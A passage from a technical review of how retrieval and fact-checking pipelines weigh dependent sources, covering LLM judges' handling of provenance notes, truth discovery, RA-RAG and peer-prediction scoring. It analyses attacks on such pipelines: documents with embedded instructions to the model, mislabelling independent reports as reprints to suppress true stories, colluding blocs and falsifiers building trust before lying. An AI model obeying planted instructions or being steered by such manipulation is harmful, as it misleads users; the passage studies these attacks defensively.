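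Giving better sources more votes does not solve the problem unless the weights reflect how reliable the sources are. Wu describes a system in use at the software company Atlassian that consults up to 25 sources and gives each a hand-set weight of 0, 0.3 or 1.0. Suppose two weak sources each assert 55% of true claims and 35% of false ones, while a better source asserts 75% of true claims and 25% of false ones. If all three have a weight of 0.3, a claim that only the two weak sources assert gets 0.6 votes, and a claim that only the better source asserts gets 0.3. Yet the second claim is more probable, because moving from silence to assertion adds 0.82 to the log-odds for each weak source and 2.20 for the better one. No threshold on the votes can accept the second claim and reject the first.

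The remedy is to add the log-odds for assertions and for silences, then set the threshold on the resulting posterior. The builder must estimate how often each source, or type of source, asserts claims that are true and how often it asserts claims that are false. Wu derived the remedy but tested neither it nor the prediction that the existing system makes more mistakes on cases with many sources. The argument for the remedy is therefore mathematical, and it depends on how accurately the builder can estimate the rates.

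The drift also depends on silence being evidence. When a panel of models all answer the same question, each has considered the claim. In retrieval-augmented generation, a passage that the search did not return is absent rather than silent, and Wu notes that the drift may then disappear. A pipeline that searches particular outlets falls between these cases. If an outlet would report a genuine ban on Truth Social with probability 0.6 and a false one with probability 0.02, finding nothing in its archive subtracts 0.90 from the log-odds, slightly more than a denial from a source with a reliability of 0.7. For an obscure local story that the outlet would probably ignore even if it were true, finding nothing subtracts almost nothing.

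Silences can share an origin too. If six newspapers with one owner take their foreign coverage from a single desk, a story's absence from all six reflects one editorial decision. Wu's discount for related sources applies to silences as well as assertions, so six silent newspapers would lower the posterior by little more than one would.

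## Telling the model which reports share an origin

The formulas for weighing dependent reports apply when software combines the reports, but nobody can directly set how much weight a language model gives each one. If a pipeline has data on which reports share an origin, it can remove all but one from each group before the model reads them, or it can leave them all in the prompt and explain how they are related. Leaving them in keeps whatever the later reports add, but it helps only if the model acts on the explanation.

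Suppose three outlets carry one agency story claiming that Zelensky banned Truth Social, and a fourth outlet has done its own reporting. The pipeline can describe this in several ways:

| Option | Example |
|---|---|
| Note | "Reports 1 to 3 are reprints of one agency story." |
| Provenance table | "Report 1: agency story 4471. Report 2: agency story 4471. Report 3: agency story 4471. Report 4: own reporting." |
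| Grouping by source | The heading "Source A" above reports 1 to 3, and "Source B" above report 4 |
| Count-once instruction | "Use only the earliest report from each source and ignore its other reports." |

Notes, tables and headings supply facts about the reports' origins, from which the model must infer how to weigh the reports, while a count-once instruction specifies how to count them. Many real prompts combine the two.

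### Notes and provenance tables

Metales and colleagues tested a note and a provenance table on the 80 false claims about invented people. The note came directly after the reports and stated that they were all reprints of one wire story. The provenance table listed each report's outlet and gave the same wire-story number for all three, without explaining what that implied. The table below shows the share of false claims each judge accepted.

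| Reports and added text | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 report, nothing added | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| 3 copies, nothing added | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 3 copies, one-source note | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| 10 copies, one-source note | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 3 copies, provenance table | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 3 copies, false note that they are independent | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
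| 3 wordings, nothing added | 0.34 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 wordings, note that they are rewrites of one story | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.36 |

None of the four judges used the one-source note correctly, which would have meant accepting as many claims as after a single report. The note made no significant difference to phi4 or Llama 3.2. Gemini Pro overcorrected and accepted no claims, compared with 64% after one report. It also rejected every true claim about an invented person. The researchers conclude that Gemini Pro treated the note as a warning instead of using it to count sources.

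Gemini Flash also appears to treat repetition as a reason to doubt a claim, rather than counting independent sources. With the note, ten copies should count the same as three, but Flash accepted 79% of claims after three copies and only 20% after ten.

Part of Gemini Pro's overreaction comes from the forced choice between True and False. When it could also answer "Unsure", it did so for every claim that carried the one-source note and for 89% of claims after a single report, so the gap shrank from 64 percentage points to 11. A pipeline that uses such notes should include the "Unsure" option, so that it can hold single-source claims for more evidence instead of counting them as false.

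Llama 3.2 and Gemini Flash responded more to the bare provenance table than to the note, while phi4 responded to neither. The table's larger effect is a little surprising, since it left the models to draw the conclusion themselves. Even with the table, Llama 3.2 accepted 42% of the claims, seven times its rate when given only one report.

The team also tried labels that were false or possibly false. Labeling three identical copies as independent did not significantly raise any judge's acceptance. Labeling three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story cut Gemini Pro's acceptance from 100% to 36%, although nothing else in the prompt showed that they shared a source.

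That asymmetry protects against an attacker who labels copies as independent. It also lets an attacker suppress a true story by getting the pipeline to label independent reports as reprints. A detector that wrongly links two independent reports would do the same damage. When a match is uncertain, removing the supposed duplicates is safer with Gemini Pro than adding a note that the reports share an origin. If the match is wrong, the judge still has one report, which it accepts 64% of the time, whereas a mistaken note could remove nearly all the claim's support.

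### Recognising a shared origin without using it

Some models can identify a shared origin when asked directly but still disregard it when they combine the evidence, so a judge that ignores a note about origin has not necessarily misunderstood it. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, using medical research, where one clinical trial often produces several publications. A later paper on the same patients can add detail about that trial, but it is not evidence from a second one.

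One of their test cases concerns the migraine drug erenumab. The initial evidence is the main report of a trial called STRIVE, to which the researchers added a later analysis of STRIVE and the main report of a separate trial, ARISE. In the recognition task, the model saw both added papers and had to choose the one that provided independent evidence. In the aggregation task, a fresh prompt showed the initial evidence with only one of the added papers, and the model assessed the claim in a structured answer that included a flag for independent corroboration. The researchers counted a case as over-crediting if the model set that flag for the second STRIVE paper.

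They built three such cases, on migraine, asthma and kidney disease. For each case, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chose the separate trial in all 10 recognition calls but over-credited the same-trial paper in all 5 aggregation calls. It handled exact repeats correctly, so its mistake was specific to a new publication with new text. Two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3-8B, showed the same gap between recognition and aggregation in some cases.

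A difference between the two prompts may explain part of GPT-5.5's result. The recognition prompt defined independent evidence and specified that a follow-up or subgroup analysis of the same trial does not qualify. The aggregation prompt had no such definition, so GPT-5.5 may have linked both papers to STRIVE and still interpreted "independent corroboration" more loosely than the researchers intended. A later test on the kidney case fits this explanation, since GPT-5.5's over-crediting fell from 5 of 5 calls to 0 of 5 when the prompt included the general rule that same-trial reports are not independent. Qwen3-4B over-credited the paper in 5 of 5 calls even when told that the paper came from the same trial, so a missing definition cannot explain its behaviour.

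Krishna and colleagues then tried a grouping instruction on two more cases. In the prompt, they showed the model study identifiers and told it to group reports by trial before judging, and not to count several reports of one trial as several trials. The table shows the share of valid answers that over-credited the same-trial paper.

| Model | HIV treatment: before | HIV treatment: with grouping | Lung cancer: before | Lung cancer: with grouping |
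|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4/5 | 0/5 | 4/5 | 0/5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 | No valid answers |
| Ministral-3-8B | No valid answers | No valid answers | 5/5 | 0/5 |

The instruction fixed GPT-5.5's error without the side effect seen in Gemini Pro. GPT-5.5 still credited the separate trial in 5 of 5 calls for both cases, as did every other model that gave valid answers.

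These samples are very small. The five calls repeat the same prompt, so they measure how consistent a model is, and the evidence for the grouping instruction comes from two medical questions. The researchers selected their cases and do not present them as typical of medical literature. The results show that a model can recognize that reports share an origin without using that fact in its answer, and that the grouping instruction corrected this for one strong model on two questions. They are not enough to estimate how often either would happen elsewhere.

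### The same gap in a larger test

*What Counts as Evidence?* has the larger sample, with 13 models and 500 invented scenarios. In its main test of source reliability, two sources contradict each other. One was right in 7 of its 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers swapped these records, changed nothing else, and measured the change in how often the model chose a given answer across scenarios. If nothing else distinguishes the sources, the model should always choose the answer from the source with the better record, so the swap should change that share by 100 percentage points.

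The study used an eight-condition design that varied independence, the sources' records and the quality of the current evidence. It also varied independence in a separate comparison, where two speakers relayed either the same observation or separate ones. The table shows results for six of the models on the 300 most closely controlled scenarios, with effects in percentage points.

| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of swapping records | Effect of independence, eight-condition design | Effect of independence, two speakers |
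|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 27.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 35.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 42.3 |

All six models could identify the source with the better record, but the record's influence on their choices ranged from none to total. For Qwen3.5-27B, the researchers repeated the analysis using only scenarios in which it had identified the better source both times they asked. The effect was still only 0.7 points, so failure to identify the better source does not explain why the effect was small.

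Sensitivity to independence varied just as much, and a single model's result can depend heavily on the design. In the eight-condition design, independence moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 0.7 points, but source records alone moved them by 94.3, which left at most 5.7 points for any other factor. When the records could not settle the question, independence moved its choices by 42.3 points. An auditor who wants to know whether a model notices shared origins should therefore test it where no stronger cue decides the answer.

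The two-speaker comparison was the final step, and the earlier steps show how much repetition counted by itself. For Claude Opus 4.7, repeating one report moved the choice by 17.3 points, having a second speaker relay it added 9.7, and giving the second speaker a separate observation added 27.0, so about half of the total movement came from steps that added no evidence. For Qwen3.5-27B, the same steps added 2.0, 5.7 and 58.7 points, which is much closer to what a careful reader would do.

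### Restating the facts and adding a rule

The same study tested whether a better prompt could make models use facts they already recognised. It ran three Qwen models on all 500 scenarios with five versions of the prompt. The first was the original. The second added irrelevant material of similar length, to control for length. The third restated the relevant facts about records, evidence and origins in prose, and the fourth put them in a ledger, a structured record organised by source. The fifth kept the ledger and added a general rule for weighting evidence, which did not reveal the answer in any scenario.

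| Effect of swapping records (percentage points) | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Below 1 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Facts restated in prose | Below 1 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Same facts in a ledger | Below 1 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Ledger and weighting rule | Below 1 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts helped the two larger models, and the weighting rule helped them much more. Arranging the facts as a ledger instead of prose did not significantly change their use of source records, but it increased their response to separate origins by about 10 points. The smallest model never used the records, but the weighting rule raised its response to separate origins from 36.2 to 58.2 points.

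The main finding for prompt designers is that displaying provenance neatly may achieve little unless the prompt also explains how to use it. GPT-5.5's improvement in the kidney case is consistent with this. However, the evidence here comes from three models of one family and measures how far a fact moves the choice. A model can also respond too strongly, as Gemini Pro did, so the next step is to compare its answers with the correct probabilities.

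### Measuring gain against the correct answer

Shao and colleagues made that comparison with the six-report cases for which they had calculated exact probabilities (reliability 0.65, dependence from 0 for independent reports to 1 for copies). They gave each case to a model twice in fresh prompts, once as a plain list of reports and once with a count-once instruction. The instruction told the model to use only the earliest report from each source and treat it as correct with the stated reliability.

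If *b* is the exact posterior, *q* the model's answer to the plain list and *q*′ its answer with the instruction, the paired gain is the average of

(*q* − *b*)² − (*q*′ − *b*)²

The gain is positive when the instruction brought the same model closer to the correct probability and negative when it pushed the model further away.

Whether the count-once instruction helps or hurts depends on what the model did without it. Suppose the prior odds are even and all six reports say yes. The correct posterior is 0.976 if the reports are independent and 0.775 if each source's later reports are copies. A model that follows the instruction answers 0.775 in both cases. The table shows the resulting gain for three hypothetical models.

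| Answer without the instruction | Gain if reports are independent | Gain if later reports are copies |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in both situations | −0.040 | 0 |
| Always counts all six reports (0.976) | −0.040 | +0.040 |
| Always stays at the prior (0.50) | +0.186 | +0.076 |

If a model was already right, telling it which reports share an origin can only make it less accurate. If it counts every report, this information helps when the reports are copies and hurts when they are not. A model that barely responds to evidence improves in both cases, because even an instruction to use two of the six reports moves it in the right direction.

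The models tested came close to these patterns. The next table gives their results when reports were truly independent, from 744 cases each. "Followed the rule" means the answer was within 0.001 of the rule's.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the rule | 744 | 744 | 727 | 165 |
| Mean squared error without the instruction | Below 0.0001 | Below 0.0001 | 0.0139 | 0.0789 |
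| Mean squared error with the instruction | 0.0441 | 0.0441 | 0.0434 | 0.0648 |
| Paired gain | −0.0440 | −0.0441 | −0.0295 | +0.0140 |

Opus and Sol calculated the correct probability almost every time before they were instructed to discard four of six useful reports. They followed the instruction perfectly, and their typical error rose to about 0.21 in probability.

Luna was the only one of the four models to gain from the instruction, though it hardly followed the rule. Its answer matched the rule's 165 times, but in 164 of those cases the rule's answer equaled the prior probability, which was the answer Luna gave most often anyway. In the 415 cases where the rule's answer differed from the prior, Luna matched it once. The instruction still moved its other answers towards the correct ones on average. An auditor who measured only how often the models followed the rule would have ranked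 them in the reverse order of benefit.

Haiku shows how the value of the instruction changes with dependence:

| Dependence | Error without the instruction | Error with the instruction | Paired gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0139 | 0.0434 | −0.0295 |
| 0.3 | 0.0185 | 0.0251 | −0.0066 |
| 0.6 | 0.0221 | 0.0126 | +0.0095 |
| 1 | 0.0312 | 0.0010 | +0.0302 |

Without the instruction, Haiku gave agreeing reports from one source too much weight at every level of dependence. When the reports were copies, it counted three of them as about 2.9 reports instead of 1. As dependence rises, Haiku's own error grows and the error from discarding later reports falls to zero, so the instruction starts to help at a dependence level between 0.3 and 0.6.

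If each question's reports were either fully independent or exact copies, the instruction would help Haiku overall only if more than 49% of questions had copied reports (0.0295 divided by 0.0597). It would not help Opus or Sol at any percentage, because they gain nothing even on copies.

### Gentler wording and grouping

The count-once instruction is blunt, so the researchers also tried a note that described dependence without giving a number. It explained that a copy adds nothing new, that different reports from one source may add something, and that the model should avoid counting them too much or too little. The largest loss for any of the four models at any level was 0.0002, but the gains were also small. On copies, Haiku gained only 0.0027 from this note, compared with 0.0302 from the count-once instruction.

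Grouping the reports under source headings also did little on average, with mean gains between 0.0009 and 0.0017. At a dependence of 0.3, it made Haiku slightly worse and Luna slightly better. Headings are easy to add and fairly safe, but they are a weak remedy for a model that overcounts repeated reports.

Results from two open models are further evidence that findings do not transfer between models. Qwen2.5-32B improved with the count-once instruction at every level of dependence, although it followed the rule in only 169 of 2,976 cases. Gemma-3-27B lost 0.0255 on independent reports and gained 0.0429 on copies. Both models received a slightly different prompt from the other four, so the comparison is only approximate.

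All of these figures come from prompts that included the reliability, the dependence and the process that generated the reports. Few real pipelines have all this information. In a later run, the researchers replaced the exact dependence with a verbal description and withheld some other parameters. Opus and Sol then matched the full-information answer in 319 and 435 of 998 cases, down from all 998. The instruction did so much harm because the models were nearly perfect without it, which may not be true in ordinary use. The experiment is better evidence that an instruction can hurt an accurate model than of how accurate these models would be on real news.

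### Choosing one report or training the model

Some approaches change the model or what it reads, and Shao and colleagues compare two of these with their own. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* studies groups of records that partly copy and partly complement one another. It tests putting rules in the prompt and choosing one representative of each group outside the model. Its standard gives every group a weight of one, which is right for exact copies but would be too low for partly dependent reports. Choosing the representative outside the model has one clear advantage: it doesn't rely on the model following instructions, which matters for judges such as phi4 that ignored both the note and the table.

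*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, by Huang and colleagues, instead trains the model to match answers calculated with Bayes' rule. In principle, this can teach the model to give a report partial weight, which a count-once instruction cannot express. Training requires access to the model's parameters and enough examples with known origins and correct probabilities, so it suits a team that runs its own open model better than one that rents a commercial model.

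### Deciding whether to adopt an instruction

Obedience is a poor guide, so the decision has to be based on comparing the answers the pipeline's own model gives with and without the instruction. Shao and colleagues describe two ways to do this.

If the pipeline already has estimates of reliability and dependence, the builder can generate artificial cases from them and compare both sets of answers with exact probabilities. This needs no labelled questions and shows the gain at each level of dependence, but the accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the estimates. It is also cheap, since testing one instruction on the full set of cases takes 5,952 requests, and all 14,400 requests in the study cost between $0.43 and about $80 per model.

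A builder who has real questions with known answers does not need an exact posterior. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The drop in the average Brier score after adding the instruction estimates the paired gain. This takes more questions than using exact probabilities because real outcomes are noisier. For example, suppose the correct probability is 0.775 and the answers with and without the instruction differ by 0.2 on every question. Counting only chance in the outcomes, a margin of error of 0.014, the size of Luna's gain, requires about 550 independent questions. A margin of 0.03 requires about 120.

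The following rule applies to either method:

1. Run the model without the instruction, in the format the pipeline will use. Format matters: when Shao and colleagues changed the sentence specifying the answer format and repeated the test later, the number of Haiku's answers that matched the exact posterior fell from 375 to 75 out of 998.
2. On artificial cases, stop if the error is already negligible, because no instruction can gain more than the error it starts with.
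3. Run the same questions with the instruction. Include true and false claims, and both independent and dependent reports, in roughly the proportions the pipeline meets.
4. Calculate the gain and its 95% interval, treating questions about one event as a cluster. Decide beforehand how large a gain would justify the extra tokens and delay.
5. Adopt the instruction only if the whole interval lies above that minimum. Otherwise keep the plain prompt, and repeat the test whenever the model or the prompt changes.

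## Estimating which sources to trust without known answers

The formulas for weighing reports all require each source's reliability. A builder can measure it by checking a sample of the source's past reports, but this is slow, and a web search may return dozens of sites that nobody has assessed. But the builder usually has the same sources' answers to many questions. If two sites agree far more often than chance would explain, one possible reason is that both are usually right. Database researchers use the term "truth discovery" for methods that infer correct answers and source reliability together from such patterns.

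### A loop that learns from agreement

Truth discovery relies on the fact that most questions have one correct answer and many wrong ones. Sources that check the facts tend to arrive at the same answer, while their mistakes scatter. A simple version works like this:

1. Give every source a weight of 1.
2. For each question, add up the weights behind each answer and choose the answer with the highest total.
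3. Set each source's weight to the share of its answers that match the chosen ones.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the weights stop changing.

When sources are independent, estimating trust without known answers usually lets careful sources outvote careless ones, but copying can reverse this. Suppose five sites answer ten questions. Two honest sites each get nine right, with one missing question 1 and the other missing question 2. The other three copy a feed that gets only the first four right.

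| Site | True reliability | Starting weight | Weight after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each honest site | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Each copying site | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The three copiers win every vote in the first round, so the loop takes all ten of the feed's answers as correct. The copiers match all ten, while each honest site matches only three. In the next round the copiers' combined weight stays at 3 while the honest sites' falls from 2 to 0.6, and the weights stop changing.

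The copiers can also win questions that they would have lost in a plain vote. Suppose only one copier answers an eleventh question, and both honest sites contradict it. The honest sites would win a plain vote by two to one, but the copier wins the weighted vote by 1.0 to 0.6.

### Shared errors as evidence of copying

If two pupils make the same odd mistakes, they have probably copied, whereas matching correct answers may only mean that both studied. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) uses probabilities to apply this reasoning to websites that copy from one another without saying so. A companion paper, *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009), mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs as an example of a false story that spread across sources.

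The calculation needs three quantities: the probability ε that a source's own answer is wrong, the number *n* of possible wrong answers, and the probability *c* that a copier copies any given answer. Two independent sources give the same correct answer with probability (1 − ε)². They give the same wrong answer with probability ε²/*n*, because both must err and also pick the same error out of *n*. If one copies from the other, these probabilities become

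- same correct answer: *c*(1 − ε) + (1 − *c*)(1 − ε)²
- same wrong answer: *c*ε + (1 − *c*)ε²/*n*

The table uses ε = 0.2, *n* = 100 and *c* = 0.8, the values the researchers chose for their test on real data.

| Two sources' answers to one question | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same correct answer | 0.640 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| Same wrong answer | 0.0004 | 0.160 | 400 |
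| Different answers | 0.360 | 0.072 | 0.2 |

Suppose the prior probability that one source copies another is 0.2. If the two sources share ten correct answers, the probability rises only to 0.61, but if one of the ten shared answers is wrong, it rises to 0.998. Each disagreement between the sources divides the odds of copying by five, so four disagreements outweigh one shared error.

Next, the method discounts the votes of likely copiers. It counts the sources behind an answer one at a time and multiplies each vote by (1 − *cP*) for every source already counted, where *P* is the probability that the two are dependent. With *c* = 0.8, three sites certain to be dependent count as 1 + 0.2 + 0.2² = 1.24 votes. In the ten-question example, the honest sites share eight correct answers and differ on two, which gives a 4% probability of copying and a total of 1.97 votes. The honest sites now win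 on the six questions where the feed is wrong.

This calculation requires knowing which answers are wrong, which is what the vote is meant to determine. Dong and colleagues therefore estimate copying, correct answers and reliability in turn, and repeat until the results settle. They stress that the discount must apply from the first round. In the example, starting with a plain vote would lead the method to treat the feed's errors as correct answers. It would then count the honest sites' six shared correct answers as shared errors and classify those sites as copiers.

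The paper's example has five sources that list the employers of five database researchers. The first source is right about all five researchers, the second about three, and the third about two. The fourth and fifth copy the third. A plain vote gets three employers wrong. The method initially gives a probability of 0.87 that one of the first two sources copies the other, because they share three answers. After it re-estimates which answers are correct, this probability falls to 0.18, while the probabilities for the sources that do copy stay high. It then gets four employers right. When it also estimates each source's reliability, it gets all five right, and the first source's estimated reliability rises from 0.52 to 0.97 over eleven rounds.

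To test on real data, the researchers tried to recover each book's list of authors from 24,364 listings by 877 online bookstores. They checked the author lists for 100 books against the covers.

| Method | Books with the right authors |
|---|---|
| Plain vote | 71 |
| Weights for reliability, no check for copying | 79 |
| Discount for copying, equal reliability | 83 |
| Both | 87 |
| Both, with partial credit for similar author lists | 89 |

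A hundred books are too few to tell neighbouring rows of the table apart. But across all 143 books on which the plain vote and the combined method disagreed, the combined method was right on 119 and the plain vote on 15. Reliability weights helped here even without a check for copying, though they did worse than a plain vote in a simulation where 80% of the sources were copiers.

Because the method compares answers and ignores wording, it can catch rewrites that text-based detectors miss. It can also catch collusion if the same sources tell the same lies about enough questions. Shared errors are much weaker evidence of copying on yes-or-no questions. The published model requires at least two possible wrong answers, and with only one, the same formula gives a shared error a ratio of 4.2 instead of 400. To find which sources copy, a pipeline should therefore compare their answers to questions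 such as "who", "when" and "how much".

### Reliability-Aware RAG

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park et al., 2024) applied the simple loop to language models. In its system, Reliability-Aware RAG (RA-RAG), a model answers each question several times, using one source's documents each time. It replies "I don't know" if the source has nothing relevant. A second model groups answers that mean the same thing, so "24 hours" and "one day" would count as one answer.

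The system also checks that the retrieved passages support each answer. Without this check, the model often answered from its own knowledge when the passages were irrelevant, and was right 26% of the time, so a source could earn credit for information it never published. The check reduced that rate to 4%. In a test with four unreliable sources that covered few questions, it raised final accuracy from 0.490 to 0.537.

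A source's estimated reliability *w* is the share of its answers that match the weighted vote, excluding "I don't know" answers. With *N* sources, its weight in the next vote is *Nw* − 1, so a source that matches one time in *N* gets zero weight, and one that matches less often gets negative weight. Once the weights settle, the system answers each new question using the four most reliable sources with relevant information. With 1,000 sources, this limit cut the cost per question by 99% and lowered accuracy only from 0.780 to 0.768.

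The main tests used three sets of trivia and search questions, with 200 questions for estimating reliability and 1,400 for testing. In the hardest version, some of the nine sources were adversaries that told the truth 10% of the time, and the rest told it 90% of the time. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

| Adversaries among nine sources | Standard RAG | Equal votes | RA-RAG | Votes weighted by true reliability |
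|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.612 | 0.740 | 0.737 | 0.745 |
| 4 | 0.458 | 0.634 | 0.696 | 0.699 |
| 5 | 0.409 | 0.557 | 0.672 | 0.670 |
| 7 | 0.294 | 0.327 | 0.558 | 0.558 |

RA-RAG did almost as well as a system that knew the sources' true reliabilities, even when seven of the nine sources were adversaries. Agreement could identify the two honest sources because the adversaries rarely gave the same wrong answer. Each source had documents on 60% of the questions, and when it was wrong, it picked one of nine wrong answers independently. With seven adversaries, the correct answer therefore received an average of 1.5 votes per question, and each wrong answer received 0.43. If the adversaries had all told the same lie each time, that lie would have received 3.8 votes.

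The test therefore shows that the loop can handle many independent liars, but it doesn't include sources that copy each other. RA-RAG has no discount for shared errors. In the ten-question example, its formula would give each copier a weight of 4 and each honest site 0.5, so the copiers would outvote the honest sites 12 to 1.

Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and one account on the social network X, using Google News to check their claims. The estimates were 0.175, 0.539 and 0.660, while the actual shares of true claims were 0.165, 0.606 and 0.738. The method ranked the three correctly but underestimated the two more reliable ones. Fact-checkers had already examined the politicians' claims, so news coverage was plentiful. The researchers expect the method to work less well on specialised topics with few sources to compare.

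Later work has tried other ways to obtain the weights. The system in *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) scores the documents used in each answer and updates their sources' reliability after every query, whereas RA-RAG estimates reliability in advance. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, skip estimation and multiply each document's search score by a fixed value for its type of source. On 120 health documents, this raised precision among the top five results from 0.48 to 0.72. Sources that copy each other cannot raise their fixed weights by agreeing, but the approach works only if the documents' metadata shows which sources are poor.

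### Rewarding informative agreement

Sources can also agree by saying the same thing about everything. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) presents a score that gives no credit for this kind of agreement. The method comes from peer prediction, a branch of economics that studies how to reward people for honest answers when nobody can check them.

To score one source, a language model drafts a summary from the other sources' documents and splits it into single factual claims. For each claim, the model records whether each source supports it, contradicts it or takes no position. Leaving out the source being scored prevents its documents from influencing which claims determine its score. To save time in the experiments, the sources were split into two halves, and each half was scored on claims from the other.

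The score compares the source with each peer in turn:

score = (how often they take the same side on the same claim) − (how often they take the same side on two different claims)

Suppose half the claims are true, and two sources each judge 90% of them correctly and independently. Their verdicts on the same claim match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and their verdicts on two different claims match 50% of the time. Their score is the difference between the two rates, 0.32. Two sources that contradict every claim match 100% of the time in both comparisons, so they score zero.

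In general, the expected score for a pair of sources is 2π(1 − π)α₁α₂η₁η₂, where π is the share of claims that are true. Each α is the share of claims that the source either supports or contradicts, and each η is the source's probability of supporting a true claim minus its probability of supporting a false one. If a source is equally likely to support true and false claims, its η is zero. A source with real information has its highest η when it reports what it found, so honest reporting gives it the best expected score if its peers are informative on average. The system averages each source's score over all its peers and writes the final summary using only sources whose average is above a threshold.

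In the main test, the system received seven generated documents per question: four full paraphrases of a correct reference passage, one short correct answer, one deceptive article, and one false article with embedded instructions to the model. On the 1,299 questions of ClashEval, a benchmark about conflicting evidence, the method answered 77.1% correctly, compared with 15.6% for an ordinary summary and 38.4% for a summary restricted to claims with majority support. The method costs about seven cents per question.

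A second ClashEval test added four coordinated documents that contained no facts, only instructions for the model to treat every claim as contradicted. The researchers compared their score with one based on how often a source agreed with the majority.

| Source | Average majority score | Average peer score |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful sources | −0.28 to −0.21 | 0.030 to 0.032 |
| Uninformative bloc | 0.93 to 0.94 | 0.0003 to 0.0006 |
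| False article with embedded instructions | 0.63 | 0.002 |

Majority scoring ranked the bloc highest and the truthful sources lowest. Filtering sources by that score produced correct answers 9.5% of the time, little better than the 7.7% from using every source, while filtering by the peer score produced 74.2%.

The bloc did lower the peer scores of truthful sources, which averaged about 0.095 in the main ClashEval test but only 0.03 here, partly because four of their peers now contributed nothing. The researchers had lowered the threshold from 0.06 to 0.01 for this test. At 0.06, the average truthful source would have failed too. An attacker may therefore be able to push truthful sources below a fixed threshold without raising its own score.

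### Collusion on specific claims

Contradicting everything is a clumsy strategy, and real propaganda makes specific claims. Suppose three colluding sources follow a script that supports half of the claims and contradicts the rest, regardless of the truth. They match one another 100% of the time on the same claim and 50% of the time on different claims, so each pair scores 0.5. If the other four sources are honest and each pair of them scores 0.32, each colluder averages 0.167 over its six peers and each honest source averages 0.160. The colluders score slightly higher even though the honest sources outnumber them.

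The proof does not cover this case because it assumes that the sources are independent, and a shared script breaks that assumption. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that near-duplicate sources also break it and propose removing them beforehand by comparing meaning. That would do little against colluders who each write their own account. The method of Dong and colleagues is more likely to work, because the script produces shared errors, but it must first identify them as errors.

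A single lie in an otherwise accurate article is harder still to detect, and it is enough for an attacker who cares about only one claim. Under the assumptions of the proof, a source that reverses a fraction φ of its honest stances keeps 1 − 2φ of its score. One false claim in ten would lower a score of 0.095 to 0.076, still above the threshold of 0.06. The paper's guarantee against lying covers only sources that change more than a certain share of their stances, because the paper treats smaller changes as indistinguishable from noise.

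### Agreement through a shared origin

The experiments on language models also do not test the case in which the false reports share an origin and the true ones do not. Jiang and colleagues made their truthful sources by paraphrasing one reference passage. Hwang and colleagues drew theirs from a pool of paraphrased Wikipedia documents and made the false answers differ from one another. In both studies, the truthful sources agreed partly because they repeated the same text. Sources that paraphrased a false passage in the same way would have agreed just as much and been rated just as reliable.

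More data of the same kind will not always show which sources to trust. If two groups of three sources always agree within the group and always contradict the other group, the answers look the same whichever group is honest. Every method breaks this tie with an assumption. Dong and colleagues assume that an independent source is more likely to give the true answer than any particular false one. RA-RAG assumes that its first, unweighted vote is mostly right. Jiang and colleagues concede that if ten sources give one answer and one gives another, agreement alone gives no reason to prefer the lone source. They suggest adding outside knowledge, such as a higher starting weight for outlets with a known record.

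A builder can get that knowledge by verifying a few answers. In the ten-question example, suppose the builder checks ten further questions. A source with a reliability of 0.4 would get eight or more right about 1% of the time, compared with 93% for a source with a reliability of 0.9. The questions should come from topics on which the sources disagree, since almost any site can get uncontested facts right.

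### A good record before the lie

Attackers can also earn trust before giving false answers. Dong and colleagues simulated groups of falsifiers trying to overturn true answers in a pool of 25 other sources, only five of which were independent. One falsifier acted as leader, and on all the questions they were not targeting, the followers either copied the leader or picked an answer at random.

| Leader's errors on other questions | Share copied by followers | Answers to overturn | Falsifiers needed |
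|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 1 | 1,000 were not enough |
| None | 100% | 1 | 1,000 were not enough |
| 50% | 80% | 1 | About 500 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 6 |
| None | 80% | 1 | 4 |
| None | 80% | 5 | More than 700 |

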